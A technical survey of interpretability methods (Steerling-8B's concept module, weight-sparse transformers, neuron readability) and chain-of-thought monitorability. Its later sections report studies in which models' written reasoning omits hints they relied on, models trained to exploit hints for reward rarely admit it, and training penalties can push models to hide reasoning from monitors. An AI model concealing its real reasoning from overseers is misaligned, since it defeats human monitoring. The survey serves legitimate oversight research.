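The known part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation. A small network computes each activation kᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, from h. Each direction Kᵢ is fixed once the model has learned it in training. The unknown part û has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts that the model discovered during training. People can name these only after training, by looking at what each one does. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

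The last layer is linear, which means that it multiplies and adds but does nothing more complicated. The logit of any token y therefore splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of weights for token y, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each named concept adds kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the logit. If its activation kᵢ is 0.8 and Kᵢ·W_y is 1.5, it adds 1.2. Setting the activation to zero, with everything else held fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 1.2.

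This exact split is useful only if the residual ε is small and the concepts are named correctly, and training has to achieve both. The three parts always add up to h because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would still add up if the concepts fitted the text badly or if someone shuffled all the names.

### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight.

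The standard language modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of the masked tokens. It keeps the text fluent but does not help make the concepts meaningful.

The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the training procedure first computes the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

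If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. With this P, the loss is low if the chunk has the label and high if it doesn't. A missing label therefore counts as evidence that the concept is absent, although the annotator may have overlooked the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled known concepts leave out, and the residual shrinks as the unknown concepts get better at this.

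The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Without it, the model could encode "medicine" both under its name and in several unnamed concepts, so removing the named one would have little effect. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so it can miss nonlinear overlap.

Two further measures discourage shortcuts. Training randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model cannot depend on it. To limit leakage, training also replaces the model's own concept activations with the correct labels, always at the start and half the time by the end of the main run. In a trial with a smaller model, the team let the replacement rate fall to zero during the main run. The model's language skills did not suffer, but its concepts matched their names much less well, with an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead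 of 3.7.

### How much the named concepts explain

Suppose Steerling-8B is summarising a loan file, and the token "refuse" has a logit of 3.8. Known concepts, which have labels, contribute +2.1, unlabelled unknown concepts contribute +1.4, and the residual contributes +0.3. The known and unknown concepts together make up the concept module, which accounts for 3.5 of the 3.8, or 92%. The known concepts alone account for 2.1, or 55%. A report that "92% of the prediction comes from concepts" would be correct, but 40% of that contribution would come from concepts without labels.

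For the real model, Madsen and colleagues measured the module's average share on text held back from training. It was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second run on better-chosen data, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a figure of over 84%. All these numbers combine known and unknown concepts, so they correspond to the 92% in the example and don't give the equivalent of the 55%. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

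The calculation uses the absolute size of each part. If the unknown concepts in the example contributed −1.4 instead of +1.4, the logit would fall to 1.0, but the module's share would still be 92%. The share therefore measures how much activity passes through the concepts, whether they raise or lower the token's logit.

Nor does a large contribution to one logit mean that a concept decided the outcome, because the model chooses between tokens by comparing their logits. Suppose the rival token "approve" has a logit of 1.6:

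| Part | "refuse" | "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | +1.4 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Residual | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Logit | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The difference of 2.2 makes "refuse" about nine times as likely as "approve", and nearly all of it comes from unnamed concepts. The known concepts might include "consumer credit" and "formal tone", which raise both tokens equally. The differences between each concept's contributions to the two tokens explain why the model chose one over the other, and the linear split makes them easy to compute.

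The residual matters less to the finished model than it did in training. According to Guide Labs, removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual. But when the team later trained a smaller model without one, it scored about 31% on a test of common-sense text completion, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. The team kept the residual and accepted that part of each prediction would have no explanation.

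### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Steerling-8B can also show which words in the prompt influenced an output, using a method called integrated gradients. The method starts with the model's representation of a masked position and moves in small steps towards the representation of the actual word. At each step it measures how sensitive the output's logit is to the change, then adds up the results. The score should reflect the difference between having the word and not having it, so the starting point should represent a missing word. Masks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so it has learned to treat them as missing information. Models that write from left to right have no equivalent, so researchers usually start from zeros or padding, which those models never learned to interpret.

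Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to concept activations. A person can then trace the words "fixed-term contract" in a letter to a concept such as "unstable income", and trace that concept to the output. The link from concept to output is exact, but the link from word to concept is an estimate of what happened across 32 layers.

To find related training data, the system converts a chunk of output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches the 11 billion training chunks for the most similar ones. The index stores each chunk in 64 bytes instead of 4,096 and still takes up about 808 gigabytes. When the team searched for 1,000 indexed chunks, the right one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

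The retrieval does not show which texts caused the output. Measuring that would require estimating how the model would have turned out without a given text, which the team considered infeasible for so much data. A passage may resemble an answer without having contributed to it, and the passage that taught the model the relevant fact may look quite different. Madsen and colleagues are clear about this, but the company's announcement describes the retrieved texts as the data that "drove the output". The similarity also depends partly on a separate embedding model, which produced the numbers in the index. A small network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format.

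A lender could use the results to look for a likely source and check a factual statement against it. Deleting the retrieved texts and retraining the model might not change its answer.

### What the design costs

The concept module is a small part of a large model. It makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B, but would make up 89% of the total in a network of 10 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues expect it to make up less than 1% of the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same length, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept currently needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its direction, so a million concepts would need more than 8 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B. A compressed format like the one the team uses for unknown concepts would reduce that number.

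To find out whether the module makes a model less capable, the team trained two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that works by diffusion, each with and without the module. The models had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each kind, the team fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation used in training. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. If readability carried a growing penalty, the module would make α less negative. Instead, α went from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset in how models improve with computation and no growing penalty.

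The paper acknowledges that the improvement in α is partly an artefact. The concept module makes up most of the smallest models, so they perform badly, which makes the gains at larger sizes look steeper. The study is evidence against a large penalty at the sizes it covered, but weaker evidence about bigger models. The largest runs with the module used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the largest without it used 10²⁰. The computing budgets for all these runs span a factor of only about 50, although the paper reports three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these models, and there is no matching model without the module to compare it with.

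The team used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results. A more flexible curve, with a minimum possible loss, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The measures of interpretability also improved with more computation in the small models. For example, the concept module's share rose, and the known and unknown parts overlapped less. The trend predicted a share of 91.5% for Steerling-8B, and the model reached 87.6%. These fits explained only half to three-quarters of the variation between models, so they support the direction of the trend better than any exact forecast.

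Scores on standard tests show how the model compares with other open models of similar size. The base models below were not trained to follow instructions, and each average covers several tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Base model, 7 tests | Instruction-trained model, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
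| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This is roughly right for the base models, where Steerling-8B scores 11% below the other six models' average of 57.8, but it scores 23% below the best of them. After instruction training, its gap to the average grows to about 26%. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also works by diffusion, scores much higher than Steerling-8B in both columns.

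These gaps combine any effect of readability with the effects of other differences in training. Steerling-8B was trained with less computation, and the team made mistakes unrelated to the concepts. It masked too much of the text late in the main run, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A second training run repaired some of the damage. Isolating the concept module's effect would require training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it.

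Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, chose the measures of interpretability and ran the tests on the model. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights, so outside researchers can check its results.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

The concept module sits at the end of the network, after 32 layers that are as opaque as those of any other transformer. If "unstable income" is active, a person can see how much it raises the logit of "refuse", but not how the model came to judge the income unstable. The model may have misread a date or relied on a stereotype about the applicant's occupation. Tracing the activation back to words in the letter narrows down the possible causes but doesn't show what the layers did with those words.

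Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They call the model inherently interpretable only for particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to an output, and don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

Most of the concepts also describe what a text is about, not the reasons for a decision, because the team derived them from the subjects of documents. For example, "credit risk" would be active both in an argument for refusing a loan and in an argument for granting it. Steerling-8B's list is therefore better suited to checking whether the model has strayed into medical advice than to checking an argument. A lender could add concepts that matter for its decisions, but would need labelled examples of each and further training.

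A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the training itself. It compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder that the developers trained to agree with labels, and calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means using an inspection tool as a training target. A model trained this way can learn to produce the expected readings while doing its real computation where the tool doesn't look. The post suggests that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

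Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model, Steerling-8B's concept directions add directly to the logits, so changing a concept's activation causes a known change in the output. This also makes it possible to steer the model through its concepts.

A concept can affect the model's decisions and still have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, but the name would leave out part of the reason. The independence loss doesn't prevent this, because it compares named concepts with unnamed ones, not with their own names. Replacing activations with correct labels does help, but the team phased this out during the second training run so that the model would learn to work from its own predictions.

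The evidence that the names fit is moderately good. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept raises most matched its name. The final model averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 4 means that most tokens fit, with minor noise. This tests how a concept affects the output, but not what activates it. For activation, Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Neither test would catch the problem in the "sports" example, because a concept can respond to sport and promote words about sport while also carrying information about gender. Researchers could detect this by changing only the gender of the people in a text about sport and checking whether the activation changes.

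After instruction training, the overlap between the known and unknown parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 on the team's measure. Unnamed concepts may therefore contain more of the information that the named concepts are meant to capture, so it is worth checking that removing a named concept from the instruction-trained model also removes the behaviour.

### Prototypes instead of labels

A language model called the Prototype Transformer, or ProtoT, learns concepts without labelled text. It replaces the attention parts of a transformer with a set of prototypes. Each prototype is a learned list of numbers that acts as a channel, gathering information from earlier text and passing it on to later positions. Some channels cover short stretches of text and others long ones. During training, prototypes came to stand for concepts that people can name, such as "woman". The design also handles long texts well,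 because its computation grows in proportion to their length, whereas that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length.

ProtoT has readable parts inside the network, where Steerling-8B is opaque. But ProtoT's developers cannot choose its concepts beforehand, and someone has to work out what each prototype means after training. A labelled bottleneck is better for a lender that must monitor a fixed list of concepts, even if the labels are imperfect. Prototypes are more useful to researchers who want to see how information moves through a model and don't yet know which concepts to look for.

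## Training language models with few connections

Steerling-8B's named concepts don't explain the transformer layers that come before them. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make such layers readable. They trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

### Why fewer connections might help

The approach rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network's features overlap because they outnumber its dimensions. Much of the evidence comes from simple cases. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes small networks trained on toy tasks that represent more features than they have neurons. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that researchers have mostly studied features that are rarely active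 and uncorrelated, but many features of real text occur together.

Superposition would make connections, as well as neurons, misleading. If three features again lie at 120 degrees to one another, and a later part of the network reads the direction of "heavy debt", the effective weight to that part is 1 from "heavy debt" and −½ from each of the other two features. The negative weights, which researchers call interference weights, are by-products of the packing.

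*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that in a one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually counteracted this connection, so it did little harm, but a person reading the weights could have mistaken it for a rule the model uses.

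This kind of packing uses many connections, so limiting connections discourages it. A neuron needs 50 weights to read a concept spread over 50 channels (a channel is one entry in a token's running list of numbers), but only one weight if the concept has its own channel. A model with a fixed number of nonzero weights can also have many more neurons and channels, so there is less need to share them.

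### How the training and pruning work

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, using a design much like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in every table and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update moved it far enough from zero. The number of weights kept fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

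The team then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another tests whether the model keeps track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are neurons and channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. An algorithm learned an on-off switch for every node by minimising

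task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off does not go to zero but stays at its average value over the training data, a method known as mean ablation. The team usually required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. When the team switched off only the nodes in the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both.

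### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To follow it, one needs to know how attention moves information. Each token has a key and a value, and the token that is collecting information has a query. The collecting token receives a weighted average of the values, in which token i has the weight

exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The circuit has two main steps. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second's as the value. The query is always positive at the last token, which therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

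Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the quotation mark and 0 at four other tokens. The quotation mark then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99%, of the attention. If its value is −1, which represents a single quotation mark, the last token receives −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

The four central components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, of which 9 belong to the circuit and 32 serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues are still optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

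### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

Another task is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if it is nested. In the circuit for this, a channel detects opening brackets. An attention part in layer 2 has a query close to zero, which gives all tokens equal weight, so it computes a plain average:

depth signal = opening brackets / tokens so far

A second attention part, in layer 4, produces "]]" if the signal is above a threshold.

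Because the model uses an average instead of a count, the team predicted two kinds of error. The first should occur in long nested lists. With an invented threshold of 0.15, a nested list of 10 tokens has a signal of 2/10 = 0.2, and the model correctly chooses "]]". If the list grows to 20 tokens, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly choose "]". The second should occur when a comment with unmatched opening brackets comes before a flat list, which should raise the signal and make the model wrongly choose "]]".

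Both attacks worked. The complete model, not just the pruned version, failed on long nested lists, and its errors followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists and may use the same method, although other methods could fail on long inputs too. The attacks are the paper's best evidence that reading a circuit can reveal something useful, because the team predicted mistakes on inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit.

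The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the team left out of the description add 1,217 more. The team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### What it costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Better software, or training methods that leave fewer neurons permanently inactive, might reduce this, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, but only its last step is readable.

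The method also requires human labour. The team explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a researcher-day, including the removal of irrelevant nodes that the algorithm had missed, and the third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly explained. For the other tasks, the evidence for interpretability is that the circuits are small, which doesn't guarantee that a person can understand them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and gives no guarantee that it will extend to more capable systems.

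### Bridges to ordinary models

Since a company is unlikely to replace its product with a model that costs 100 times as much to run, the team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. It trained the sparse model together with small networks called bridges, which translate between the two models' internal activity before each attention layer and neuron layer.

The training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also uses hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. It penalises any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. If this works, someone can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and transfer the change to the dense model.

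The team tried this in two tests on a small four-layer dense model. In the first, the input was a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The team changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to "single" and translated that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. In the second, the team bridged another sparse model to the same dense model and altered a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:", from lines like "return True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

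A bridged model loses the main advantage of an inherently interpretable one because its readable parts don't compute the product's output. They belong to a second model that imitates the one the product uses, as a sparse autoencoder does. The team suggests training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would at least reduce the compute needed.

### Does pruning find the real circuit?

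In February 2026, an Anthropic fellow replicated the main result with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. However, further tests suggested that pruning can produce a circuit the full model does not use.

One test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The original task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A model would not have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The original task needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the task.

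Some parts also behaved differently in the pruned circuits than in the complete model. One attention part focused on the person's name in the complete model but gave every word equal weight in the pruned circuit. This still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit.

The most worrying test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people in the examples used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun from Leo's gender or take the opposite of Mia's. The second method is a shortcut that always fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the shortcut, and an engineer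 who relied on one of these circuits would have wrongly expected the complete model to fail whenever both people had the same gender.

Pruning can mislead in this way because it searches over a huge number of combinations. It can switch off important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. It can also benefit from the rescaling of a network's activity before the output, which amplifies the few signals that remain. Preventing the rescaling made the circuits much larger but improved their behaviour on new sentences in only one of two models.

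The replication made one important change to the original method, setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later acknowledged that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The conclusion applied only to the pruning algorithm and left open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

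Researchers who had seen similar problems in their own work suggested switching off subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen either at random or to make the test harder. A circuit that works only because effects happen to cancel out should then fail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The criticism weakens the bracket result less than most, because the prediction held in the complete model.

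### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning. They switched off a single weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each a short program, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

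To test a description, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight only at the described places lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 90%. The researchers also restored the weight everywhere except the described places, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if the description applied to no more than half of the text. They repeated the test on new text, and the strictest measure counted only weights that passed reliably across ten samples.

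| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the neuron layers. The two story models from the February replication make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The share of readable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model, which suggests that sparse training changes the model itself, whatever faults pruning has.

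Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the short programs cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A description also shows only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. For one neuron that responds to numbers, the method produced separate descriptions for its nine incoming weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions explain more than the label "detects digits", but they do not show how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

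### Are ordinary models already readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued against the assumption behind all this work, that the neurons of ordinary models are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of superposition and now thinks the field misread them.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of them were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the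 same size and training data.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by related steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". "Do it yourself" seems unrelated to "iy" unless one knows the step between them. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the estimate depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job.

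Later work supports part of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many modules. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in those modules raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is simple although its triggers seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two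 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Readable neurons are less useful if a person has to read very many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

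The evidence for readable neurons is also compatible with some superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running list of numbers that connects the layers, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. If so, an engineer could understand individual neurons in an ordinary model and still be misled by the connections between them. The one-layer model that linked "IN" to "utions" shows how hard those connections can be to simplify. After rewriting the model as connections between more readable parts, researchers could remove the least effective 70% of them with almost no harm to its predictions. But the connections that helped its predictions still outnumbered the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

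## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

A large model uses far too many neurons for a person to read, even if each one has one clear function. Many language models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer, which a person can read. How much this reasoning reveals about the decision depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

### Why a model may need the written steps

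Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model computes a result in layer 30, layer 5 cannot use it, either at that token or at any later one. If the model writes the result down, every layer can use it, because the written token enters at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory and argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

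Suppose a model with 32 layers has to track a debt over 60 months, and each month's balance depends on the previous one. If each month takes at least one layer and there is no shortcut, the model cannot finish in one pass. It can finish over several passes if it writes down the balance every 20 months, and a loan officer can then read figures that the model used.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand these steps, because models learn to write from human text. But the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in writing. Other relevant reasoning may stay inside the model's layers, and a model could in principle come to use words with meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. On easier tasks, the model may write out steps only because it tends to, and further training can change that tendency.

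### Reasoning written as a justification

A model can also reach an answer first and then write an argument for it. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, someone can edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. For example, they could change the amount an applicant has left each month from €1,000 to €100. If the model switches from "approve" to "refuse", its answer depended on that figure. If it still approves, the figure may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the error.

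In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that superficial cues in a prompt could change a model's answer while its written reasoning gave a different explanation.

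These early results came from models without today's extensive training in reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, describes later work in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems needed more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. Larger models without such training tended to bypass their written steps. This fits the working-memory argument, and it means results from easy questions may not hold for hard ones.

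### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The most common test plants a hint. A researcher first records the model's answer to a question, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence:

faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

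Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models mention the hints they rely on. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a text hint suggested. A Claude model judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the overall figure at 82.6%.

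| Hint | Claude judge | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion is large partly because the two methods measure different things. The phrase search counts any mention of what the professor believes, whereas the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on it. A text that mentions the professor but then argues independently for the same answer can be counted by the phrase search and rejected by the judge. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

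Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more generous judge may explain the difference. With four options, a model can also switch to the hinted one for an unrelated reason, so some apparent failures to acknowledge a hint's influence may not be failures. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

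By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of Young's reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but a short answer may leave out how the model reached it. Either way, a product that hides the reasoning from users also hides most of these references.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps or misleads. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An undisclosed reason is easy to overlook when the model's answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty about the answer, but that faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness.

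Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in how models answer ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and argue for each differently. Models trained to reason did better but were not entirely faithful.

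A loan officer can therefore learn more from what the reasoning includes than from what it leaves out. If the reasoning mentions a missed payment, the officer can check it, but the applicant's nationality may have affected the decision even if it never appears in the reasoning.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and a reward strengthens whatever led to good ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly push the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues consider this a main reason the reasoning can be informative.

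Rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning weakens that advantage. Suppose a lender penalises every chain of thought that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the neighbourhood or by using it without mentioning it, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Training on answers can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both, so training a model to give polished answers can also polish its reasoning. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences may affect it too.

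A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers leave it alone. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic problems that came with hints. The hints were correct 75% of the time, so the model could get about that share of the answers right by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training each made it mention the hints substantially more often.

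Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain. It favours reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information, which for a prompt X, reasoning C and output Y is

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

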